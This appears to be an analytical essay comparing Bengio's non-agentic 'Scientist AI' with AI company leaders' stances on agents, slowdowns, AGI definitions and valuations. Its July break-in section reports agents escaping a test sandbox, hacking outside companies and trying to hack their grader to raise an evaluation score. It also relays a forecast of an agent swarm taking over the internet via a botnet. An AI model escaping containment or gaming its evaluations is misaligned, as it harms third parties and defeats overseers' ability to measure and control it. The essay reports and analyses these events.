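Bengio's forecast depends partly on what he thinks AI company leaders believe. In 2026, several of them publicly described the dangers of agents much as Bengio does, and two promised the UN Security Council that their companies would slow down when necessary. But their remedies mostly concern how fast companies develop agents and how closely people monitor them, and would let companies keep selling agents.

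### What they want from agents

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has set the company two targets: AI that could do a research intern's work by September 2026, and AI that can do research entirely on its own by March 2028, according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world "not prepared" as AGI feels close*. Altman also called the pace of development "stressful and anxiety-inducing." Bengio worries about AI research more than any other use of agents.

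In June, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay that seems to point the other way. According to TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'*, they said some things should stay with people. They wanted people to keep a role in steering AI and settling competing priorities, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says AI Training Requires an Extremely Strong Case for Human Control* (2026). This limit is weaker than it sounds, because a person could decide that a disease deserves study and leave every later step to an agent. OpenAI could therefore honor the essay and still meet its 2028 target.

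Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, usually justifies building AI by its benefits to medicine. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Bengio thinks society can have benefits of this kind without agents. That is harder to say of the progress in coding that Amodei described in an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that AI models could hardly produce one sensible line of code four years before, and now wrote most of the code at the largest AI developers.

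### After the July break-in

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He later said on a podcast that developers might have to pace their work so that society had time to "harden" against new capabilities. This was a noticeable change for Altman, whom Axios had regarded as a leading proponent of going faster.

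Amodei gave a more alarming account in his September essay. He wrote that the agents had behaved like a fanatical collective, sacrificing themselves for the group and trying to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm that was more capable but no better behaved could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He admitted that similar but less severe incidents had occurred at Anthropic, and urged every frontier developer to act as if the break-in had been its own.

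He didn't conclude that companies should stop building agents. He thinks the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to act coherently as agents, so studying them to learn about the dangers would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He calls today's models a "gold mine of insight" and thinks spending an extra year or two on making them safe could greatly reduce the risk.

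Amodei and Bengio's most important disagreement is probably over how to deal with the faults in agents. Amodei wants time to find and fix them. Bengio thinks they come from the way developers train agents, and wants to start from a predictor trained differently. The break-in is consistent with both views. A slowdown would make Scientist AI less necessary if Amodei is right, but if Bengio is right, developers could spend much of the extra time on repairs that stop working as agents become more capable.

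### The calls to slow down

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier." It had 1,134 signatories that day, including Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and more than 1,200 by the next day, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, but they did not call for a slowdown. In a statement about the letter, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI said it believed that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and hoped to contribute to the government's work.

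By September, Amodei thought that point had come. He wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, but that pacing "does not mean halting" training or technical progress. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
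3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, responded favorably to the call for a slower pace, according to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also backed it, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), but his support does not show whether he would accept a different kind of AI.

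Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but didn't want the industry to police itself. He also pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown might well suit the leading company, which is some reason to be suspicious of Amodei's proposal. That motive explains Altman's support less well, since Karpf thought OpenAI was losing ground to Anthropic.

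### What they told the Security Council

On September 23, Bengio, Altman and Amodei addressed the UN Security Council at its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Altman said that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10 percent or 0.1 percent, as Stanciuc reported in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (2026). He also rejected the argument that AI's benefits are too important to delay, according to AFP's *At UN, OpenAI's Altman calls 'for extreme care' in AI* (2026). Amodei told the Council that badly managed AI could threaten humanity as a whole.

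The leaders' proposals were more modest than their warnings. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, rapid reporting of incidents, and secure channels for sharing news of threats. Amodei wanted a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, ways for countries to verify one another's commitments, and common tests for misuse and loss of control. Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, had more reason than most to want fewer agents, but he asked for measures such as requiring companies to share full records of what their agents do and wider use of open-source AI.

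A company could comply with all of this and still sell the same agents, perhaps a few months later, so slower development doesn't count as any of the four levels of adoption. It could still make adoption more likely, because companies that were competing less intensely might have more staff and attention to spare for trying LawZero's first products.

The day before the Council meeting, President Trump told the UN that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI. At the meeting, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with new global governance, as Borenstein and Peltz reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (2026). A company risks little by asking for rules that the most important government has already refused. But other governments could quote the companies' speeches. Britain's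 foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that the companies were telling the world that preventing disaster "cannot be left to them," and that they were right.

### What the companies have committed themselves to

Amodei's firmest commitment is his September promise that Anthropic would let in outside evaluators whether or not its rivals did. He reported in his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that the company had begun working with them. The evaluators may find out whether Anthropic keeps its other promises, but their job is to check and report, and the company still decides what to build.

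The promises to slow down are much looser. Altman told the Council that OpenAI had "unilaterally slowed down" before and would do so again. Amodei said that Anthropic would slow down "as much as necessary" to make sure each release was safe. Neither gave a threshold. According to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026), both companies released new models in the week after their leaders first called for pacing. These releases didn't necessarily break a promise, because each company judges for itself whether a model is safe enough, which would also make it hard for outsiders to show that a promise had been broken.

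Altman offered a more demanding test when he said that developers should put off training a model unless they can make an "extremely strong case" that people can keep it under control. If independent experts had to accept that case, OpenAI might struggle to make one for its agents so soon after the July break-in. Scientist AI, which is supposed to have mathematical guarantees, would then be attractive for commercial reasons as well as safety ones. Bengio asked for such a requirement in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, where he said developers should have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and to deploy. Altman wanted standards that would let countries compare evidence and verify compliance, but the accounts of his speech don't mention anyone with the power to reject a company's case.

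In a November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," because authoritarian states might get ahead, the benefits are great, and he believes safe AI is possible. He wrote that Anthropic would stop development if it no longer believed safe AI was possible, but he didn't say what evidence would change its view. The essay also outlines legislation that would bind every frontier developer, so he is evidently not relying on promises alone.

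Altman also told the Council that OpenAI didn't believe it was locked in a race that left it unable to slow down. This counts against the prisoner's dilemma, or at least the version in which a company that holds back becomes irrelevant. Shortly before, Bengio had similarly told the Council that the companies say they would slow down if they could, and that they can, though nobody should count on it. But delaying a product costs much less than replacing it with a different one. A company that releases an agent three months late loses some of three months' sales, while a company that gives up agents loses those sales for good. Altman could therefore be right that OpenAI is able to slow down and still be unwilling to consider giving up agents.

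### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft has gone further than these speeches in putting human control ahead of autonomy, at least on paper. In September it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. The draft is 37 pages long, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). Mustafa Suleyman, head of the company's AI division, presented it as a kind of constitution for future models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026).

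Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026). It requires models to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. For example, if a customer told an agent to move some records by midnight and the agent lacked permission to open one of the folders, it would have to stop and report that it had failed, even if it could get in with another employee's password. The customer wouldn't get the finished work.

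Microsoft is therefore accepting, in principle, the kind of loss that occurs when a guardrail blocks a useful action. This is evidence against the view that companies will always put finished work first, but it is weak for now. Microsoft had not yet used the draft code of conduct in training, so the draft doesn't change how the agents it sells today behave. The company was still seeking feedback, as Woollacott noted in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (2026), and meant a revised version to guide its models from 2027.

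It also assumes that AI systems will be agents, since a rule about when to abandon a task is only useful for a system that has tasks. According to a Fortune headline that ran beside Kahn's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* (2026), Suleyman, the Microsoft AI chief, forecast that AI would automate all white-collar work within 18 months. A headline is a crude summary of his views, but this one suggests that by human control he means being able to stop or overrule an agent, not having humans do the work.

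Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made a similar assumption in October. He argued that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised, and that an authorized person should always be able to stop it mid-task (*Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*, The Next Web, October 2026). Companies still employ people despite the risk of dishonesty, but they restrict what each person can reach and check what they do. Nadella would have them manage agents in much the same way.

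Microsoft could still use Scientist AI at level two under this approach. Bengio worries that ordinary alignment training may teach an agent only to look obedient, and that concern would apply if Microsoft trained its models on the code this way. A guardrail built on the predictor could separately check each action against the code's rules, and Microsoft could use one without changing the code.

### Responses to Scientist AI

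Frontier developers appear to have said very little in public about Scientist AI itself. The nearest thing to a response from a chief executive may be Altman's remark to the Security Council that he largely agreed with Bengio, who had just spoken. Bengio had called in general terms for technical solutions that make AI "safe by design," without naming Scientist AI, and had complained that the companies offered no convincing ones. Altman was agreeing about the dangers, and only in part. Bengio had listed misuse, concentration of power and loss of control, and Altman named only the last two as the main ones.

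In his October letter, Bengio wrote that Altman's and Amodei's speeches had been very similar to his own, but that their companies did not act as if their leaders truly believed they had a choice. People who agree this closely about a danger can still want quite different remedies. A chief executive who praised Scientist AI would also have to explain why their own company wasn't working on it, which may be one reason company leaders have been silent about it.

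Bengio told Goldman in January that he had spoken privately with leaders across the major AI companies and that many shared his concerns. He thought competition had convinced them that they had to stay at the frontier, and had also pushed them towards seeing their work as inherently beneficial. He called this "motivated cognition," in which people avoid thoughts that threaten their self-image, and said he had once done the same about his own research.

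This is a critic's account of other people's motives, and he has a rival design to promote, but people who have worked at Anthropic support some of it. Jacob Coxon, who had recently left the company, told Time that colleagues had accepted the race with something close to resignation and were trying to do their own part as safely as they could. Bengio quoted this in his October letter. Amodei wrote in September that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers.

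In his November essay, Amodei also wrote that Anthropic tries to start a "Race to the Top," in which its safety practices spread to other companies. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he wrote, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He expects published safety techniques to spread too, and thinks both spread most effectively when the company setting the example is in the lead.

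If he is right, a guardrail from LawZero could spread quickly once one leading company had installed it and started winning recruits because of it. Rivals would find it much harder to copy a company that replaced agents altogether, because they would have to give up sales. That company could also lose its lead, which in Amodei's view gives its example most of its influence. He adds in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't ahead. A company that fell behind by adopting a safer design would then keep some influence, so the zero that the lone adopter gets in the two-company game may be too low.

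## How companies' definitions of AGI include autonomy

Several frontier developers say they are working toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most of the mental work people do. A company whose definition of AGI requires a system that acts by itself would abandon its stated goal by giving up agents (level four), however good Scientist AI turns out to be. OpenAI's best-known definition requires autonomy, Google DeepMind's does not, and Microsoft's description of its goal limits autonomy. For several years, until April 2026, the terms between OpenAI and Microsoft also depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI.

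### Five descriptions of the goal

OpenAI defined AGI in its 2018 Charter. Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI," which he described in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Google DeepMind's definition appears in the launch essay of the DeepMind Institute, a platform for debate about AGI, according to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026). The institute's directors include Demis Hassabis and his cofounder Shane Legg. Legg uses "minimal AGI" for the lowest standard he thinks deserves the name, according to *The arrival of AGI*, Video Highlight's summary of a podcast. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman introduced "humanist superintelligence" in November 2025.

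| Goal | What the system can do | Standard | Must it act by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's AGI | Most economically valuable work | Better than humans | Yes: "highly autonomous" |
| Amodei's powerful AI | Most intellectual fields, using the tools of a remote worker | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner | Yes, for up to weeks at a time |
| Hassabis's AGI | Everything the human brain can do cognitively | The human brain | Not stated |
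| Legg's minimal AGI | Cognitive tasks that people can typically do | An ordinary person | Unclear |
| Suleyman's humanist superintelligence | Particular problems, such as medical diagnosis | Better than humans | No: autonomy is limited |

Amodei's description of powerful AI is the one that Scientist AI fits least well. He wrote that powerful AI would not only answer questions but also complete long tasks it was given on its own, as a good employee would.

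OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* leaves autonomy out, defining AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans," which a predictor could be. But deleting "highly autonomous" from the Charter's definition would still leave the requirement that a system outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A predictor could do paid work that ends in a judgment, such as reading a medical scan or forecasting demand, but most jobs also require someone to write, negotiate or change something. A person using Scientist AI might do such a job better than anyone else, but then the person, not the system, would be outperforming other people.

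The human brain is an easier standard for a non-agentic AI to meet. The brain can plan, but a predictor can estimate which plan would work without carrying any of them out. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein Test" of whether a system that knew only what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. Scientist AI is designed for much the same task, finding theories that explain the data. Legg's position is less clear. According to the podcast summary, he calls AGI an "artificial agent," but AI researchers often use "agent" loosely, and a paper he helped to write treats capability and autonomy separately.

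### Two scales

"Levels of AGI" (2023), by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reviews nine definitions of AGI and proposes one scale for capability and another for autonomy.

The capability scale compares a system with adults who have the relevant skill. A "Competent" AGI matches or beats the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. An "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, an "Exceptional" one reaches the 99th, and a superhuman one beats everyone. "Emerging" is the level below all of these, and it is where Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT in 2023. They thought Legg's idea of AGI best matched "Competent" and OpenAI's best matched "Exceptional," so the two companies could disagree about whether AGI had arrived even if they ignored autonomy.

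The autonomy scale describes how people use a system. It starts with no AI and rises through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to agent. More capable systems make the higher levels possible, but a developer can still choose a lower one. The paper compares this with self-driving cars, which people may still want to drive manually for pleasure or to teach someone to drive. It concludes that AGI "is not necessarily synonymous with autonomy."

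On these scales, Scientist AI could be superhuman in capability and still be a "consultant," which takes a substantial role only when a person calls on it. But if a laboratory ran every experiment it suggested, it would be closer to an "expert," which leads the work while people give feedback or carry out parts of it.

Another of the paper's principles, which helps the case for non-agentic AI, is that a system should qualify as AGI once it has shown it can do the tasks, whether or not anyone deploys it. Morris and colleagues criticize the Charter's economic standard partly because it seems to require deployment. Under their rule, a company could demonstrate AGI in the laboratory and never let it act in the world.

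Even when a definition of AGI leaves out autonomy, the tests for AGI may require it. In 2023 Suleyman proposed giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could make $1 million within several months, which no system could do without acting. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the nonprofit ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts an AI in unfamiliar environments where it must work out the goal and plan its actions. An AI that only makes predictions would need added software to turn its estimates into moves before it could take that test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) instead lists the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should match. It criticizes existing tests for not covering the whole range and for lacking good comparisons with people.

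Not everyone at Google expects AGI to be a consultant. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026), an essay for the DeepMind Institute, suggests that AGI may arrive through "societies of agents" that can do more together than any single model. Manyika is a director of the institute, but its essays don't represent Google's official view. A company can therefore leave autonomy out of its definition and still plan to reach AGI by building agents.

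### When a contract depended on AGI

OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft, its largest early investor, once made the arrival of AGI a legal question, because Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI reached AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) starts with OpenAI's 2019 announcement that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies," with Microsoft as its preferred partner.

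The Charter's definition was too vague to settle a dispute over such valuable rights. In December 2024 The Information reported, in a passage Willison quotes, that the companies had agreed on a financial test the year before. OpenAI would have AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This test did not consider autonomy, so a predictor that could earn that much would have counted as AGI, and the ability to do every job autonomously would not have been enough without the profits.

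Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025). Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare it too early. The agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced that month required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration. Verification would have had three main effects:

- OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft.
- Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology and to sell developers access to its models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.
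- Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030.

Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 in any case. It also became free to pursue AGI without OpenAI, and Suleyman announced humanist superintelligence the following month.

OpenAI therefore stood to gain a great deal from convincing the panel. The clause gave it a reason to reach AGI sooner, but whether that required building agents would have depended on the contract's definition of AGI. A joint statement in February 2026 said the definition had not changed.

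Two months later the companies replaced these terms. Microsoft's license still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive, according to OpenAI (2026). OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress." The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Decoder reported the same.

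In September, after OpenAI released Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia also said that month that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society pointed out that neither gave a definition or a test. Legg disagreed that AGI had arrived and said he didn't think Astra met even OpenAI's definition, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese report on a Financial Times interview. Six months earlier, a formal declaration of AGI by OpenAI would have sent the question to the panel, but under the April terms it would have changed neither Microsoft's license nor OpenAI's payments.

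*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) argues that whoever defines AGI decides when people can say it has arrived, which can move valuations and trigger regulation. Aguilera Briones tested the claim that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of the five families of definition he compared, only the one based on performance supported the claim. Three others did not, and the economic one gave no verdict without evidence that AI was replacing workers. He did the scoring alone, and his sources date from 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts may be out of date. His point about who controls the definition still fits the Microsoft clause well. Microsoft and OpenAI both had large sums at stake, and moving the decision from OpenAI to a panel was a valuable concession.

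### OpenAI's automated researcher

OpenAI also has a goal that is easier to check than AGI. In a livestream on the day of the October 2025 agreement, Altman set deadlines of September 2026 for building an AI research intern and 2028 for a full AI researcher. The full researcher would handle whole projects autonomously, according to *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025).

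OpenAI says it met the first target on time. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. Over the previous six months, however, people had still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People also set research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

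OpenAI still aims to have the full researcher by March 2028 and reports "strong progress," but its description of that system has varied. In their June essay *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) said people should keep deciding what is worth doing and listed an automated researcher among the company's three main goals. They expected that by March 2028 AI "may" do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its staff. That is a weaker target than a system that runs whole projects by itself, and OpenAI could probably meet it while people still chose and supervised the work.

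The goal isn't binding, and OpenAI says it will slow or stop development if it can't make a system safe enough. But the goal is probably a better guide than the Charter to what the company will build, because it has a date and staff already measure progress toward it. Scientist AI on its own wouldn't meet the goal. Bengio proposed using the predictor as an adviser on AI research, which would leave people to write the code and run the experiments. An agent with a LawZero guardrail could meet the goal, and so could an agent built on the predictor if it performed well enough. The goal is therefore compatible with levels two and three but not with level four.

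### Whether non-agentic AI could fulfill a company's mission

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Under its Charter, the company will try to build AGI itself, but helping someone else succeed would also fulfill the mission. OpenAI could therefore argue that it was fulfilling its mission by selling guardrails that made other companies' AGI safe. It would find this harder to argue if it persuaded everyone to give up agents, because there would then be no AGI, as the Charter defines it, to benefit anyone.

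In the Charter, OpenAI also promises to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that shares its values if that project comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years." A project to build a pure predictor would never trigger the promise, because a predictor is not highly autonomous. LawZero's planned agent might qualify, but OpenAI would work out the terms case by case, and the Charter names nobody outside the company who could decide whether the trigger had been met.

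OpenAI has since loosened its language. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, repeats the mission without defining AGI, and mentions autonomy only as something users should have. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) interprets the principles as shifting attention from AGI to the question of who holds power. Altman also wrote that the company would be open about changes to its principles, so it expects to revise them. OpenAI could change its definition of AGI to include non-agentic systems by publishing a new blog post.

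Other companies would have even less to rewrite. Anthropic's mission, as Morris and colleagues quoted it in 2023, was to "ensure transformative AI helps people and society," which a system that only answers questions could do. Amodei's description of powerful AI is a forecast and doesn't commit Anthropic to building it. Google DeepMind could call a predictor AGI if it accepted that knowing how to plan is enough. Microsoft's goal fits Scientist AI best, since Suleyman wants systems that solve particular problems with limited autonomy. However, the company's draft code of conduct is still based on the assumption that these systems will be agents.

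## What investors expect AI companies to earn from automating work

Investors value OpenAI and Anthropic at more than $1 trillion each, far more than either company's present sales would justify. The usual argument for these valuations is that AI will do work that employers now pay people to do. A company that gave up agents (level four) would need another way to earn that money, or investors willing to accept a much lower valuation.

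### Valuations, revenue and spending commitments

Anthropic went public in November at $83 a share, valuing it at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). It raised $107.3 billion, including $26 billion from a private sale to buyers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). The shares opened the next day at $111.50 and fell to about $95 by mid-afternoon (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*).

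OpenAI, which is still private, reportedly raised $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). In February, investors had valued it at $730 billion, not counting the money they were putting in (OpenAI, 2026, *Scaling AI for everyone*).

Revenue is much smaller but growing fast. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*), and another $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Most of its reported first-half loss of about $80 billion came from revaluing notes that convert into shares. Without that and other non-cash charges, Anthropic made an operating profit of $1.6 billion. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI Valuation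 Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*).

It is uncertain how much of this revenue comes from agents. Business customers supply about 85 percent of Anthropic's revenue, according to the investment firm InterCapital, and just over half of OpenAI's. Blake attributes OpenAI's business growth partly to agentic coding tools. But a law firm that only asks a chatbot questions is also a business customer, so these percentages are at best upper limits on the share that businesses pay for agents. A better hint is Anthropic's net revenue retention, which the research firm Sacra puts at about 900 percent, meaning that customers from a year earlier now spend roughly nine times as much. Those customers are unlikely to be asking nine times as many questions, so much of the increase probably comes from longer, more automated work.

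Anthropic and OpenAI have also planned heavy spending on computing. Tully counts $630 billion in seven Anthropic contracts, of which Anthropic has no right to cancel $441 billion (70 percent). Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total commitments at roughly $800 billion. OpenAI gave investors a computing target of $600 billion in February and $856 billion in July (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). It expected to spend $278 billion more cash than it took in.

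### Why labor is a bigger market than software

Suppose a business pays an accountant $80,000 a year and spends $2,000 a year on the accountant's software (these figures are invented). A program that makes the accountant 10 percent faster saves about $8,000 of the accountant's time, so the business would pay at most that much for it. An agent that does half the accountant's work could save $40,000. The agent's maker can charge several times as much as the software company and still leave the customer better off.

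According to Fortune (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal, Anthropic told investors that its potential market was worth about $30 trillion. It based this estimate on all the work that AI models could complete, in fields such as law, accounting and engineering, rather than on what businesses spend on software. OpenAI makes a similar pitch on a smaller scale. In its February announcement, it wrote that customers of Codex, its coding agent, were producing software that "once required a full engineering team."

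The argument sets a ceiling on revenue, and actual revenue could be far lower. If several companies sell agents that can do the accountant's work, they will undercut one another until the price is closer to the cost of computing than to the accountant's salary. Most of the savings would then go to customers. Anthropic charges 20 percent less for Claude Fable 5.2, its most capable generally available model, than for the version before it, which is some sign that prices are already falling. Fortune also points out that companies about to sell shares often use such estimates to justify the gap between their revenue and their valuation.

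Scientist AI would be on the software side of this comparison, because the business would still have to pay the accountant.

### The revenue that $1.5 trillion implies

A valuation implies a future revenue once someone fixes a few assumptions. Let V be the valuation today, r the yearly return investors want and t the number of years they will wait. At the end of that time, let k be the company's value divided by its yearly profit, and m the share of revenue it keeps as profit. The yearly revenue it must have reached is

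R = V × (1 + r)^t / (k × m).

If investors want a return of 10 percent a year for five years on Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation, the company must be worth $2.42 trillion in 2031, assuming it pays no dividends and issues no new shares. If investors then pay 25 times its yearly profit, and Anthropic keeps 25 percent of its revenue as profit, it would need a profit of $97 billion and revenue of about $387 billion a year. That revenue is nearly six times its third-quarter pace of $67 billion a year.

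The answer depends heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows. The lower margin is Anthropic's adjusted operating margin for the third quarter. The lowest valuation is from the research firm New Constructs, which, according to Constantin, said in October that Anthropic might be worth as little as $144 billion.

| Valuation today | Value as a multiple of profit in 2031 | Profit margin | Yearly revenue needed in 2031 |
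|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 trillion | 25 | 25% | $387 billion |
| $1.5 trillion | 40 | 25% | $242 billion |
| $1.5 trillion | 25 | 11% | $878 billion |
| $144 billion | 25 | 25% | $37 billion |

To earn $387 billion a year by answering questions, a company would need roughly 1.7 billion users paying what Anthropic's smaller customers pay. According to Sacra's figures, Anthropic has about 40 million of these customers, who supplied 26 percent of its revenue over the past year, or around $230 each. That average overstates what ordinary users pay for answers alone, since some of these customers already pay for agents. Professionals might pay more, but 100 million of them would have to pay almost $3,900 a year each.

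Advertising is the most plausible alternative source of revenue. Google's search engine, which in a sense answers questions, earns about $200 billion a year, mostly from advertisers. A company that offered only answers would need a business about twice that size and would have to build it while competing with Google. Advertisers might also want some influence over what users see, which would fit badly with a system whose main attraction is honesty.

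At the New Constructs valuation, the required $37 billion is only slightly more than Anthropic's revenue over the past year, which Sacra's figures put at about $35 billion. A company that sold predictions could conceivably earn that much and might be profitable, but at that valuation anyone who had bought Anthropic shares at $83 would have lost about 90 percent of their money.

### How much paid work agents can do

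The valuations are bets on work that agents mostly can't do yet, though agents are improving quickly. One measure of their progress is the Remote Labor Index, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI introduced in October 2025. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers who had already done the work for clients. Each consists of the client's instructions, the necessary files and the professional's finished work. The jobs include designing jewelry, drawing floor plans and animating advertisements. They took the professionals a median of 11.5 hours and cost an average of $633, although half cost $200 or less.

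An agent receives the same instructions and files as the professional. Three people then compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass.

At first, the best agent passed only 2.5 percent of the time. Agents handed in corrupt files and sometimes made an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 15.8 percent in 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 percent by November, or roughly 100 of the 240 projects. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8 percent.

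Better models explain only part of this improvement. For the Fable 5 test, the center gave agents more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project, and had a second agent criticize the first one's drafts. But customers can use similar setups, so the later scores are probably closer to what a business would get.

A pass rate of 41.3 percent may be enough to make agents worth trying on expensive jobs. The center allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project. Suppose a business spends the full $150 on an agent and hires a freelancer for $633 if the work isn't good enough. If the agent succeeds 41.3 percent of the time, regardless of a project's price, the business saves an average of $261 on freelancers, or $111 after paying for the agent. The attempt is worthwhile if checking the work costs less than $111. At Fable 5's 15.8 percent pass rate, the business would lose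 $50 before checking anything. The break-even rate, excluding the cost of checking, is about 24 percent, and no agent exceeded it until Fable 5.2. On a $200 job, however, the business would lose money even with Fable 5.2 unless the agent used much less than $150 of computing.

A developer would rather sell projects than answers because a project can bring in far more money. At Fable 5.2's prices, a 1,000-word answer costs about five cents, not counting any charge for reading the question or reasoning about it, so one project at the same $150 could bring in as much money as 3,000 such answers.

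The index is a better measure of how well agents complete projects than of how well they could do whole jobs. It leaves out work that involves talking to clients or working in a team, and it covers only 23 of the 64 categories on Upwork, the freelance site that supplied most of the projects. It also omits some programming work that is hard to judge on a web page, and agents might do better at that work. Test scores also don't show how much paid work agents are doing. Anthropic's present revenue is about 0.2 percent of the $30 trillion market it described to investors. The $387 billion in the calculation would be 1.3 percent, which seems modest only if one accepts the $30 trillion figure.

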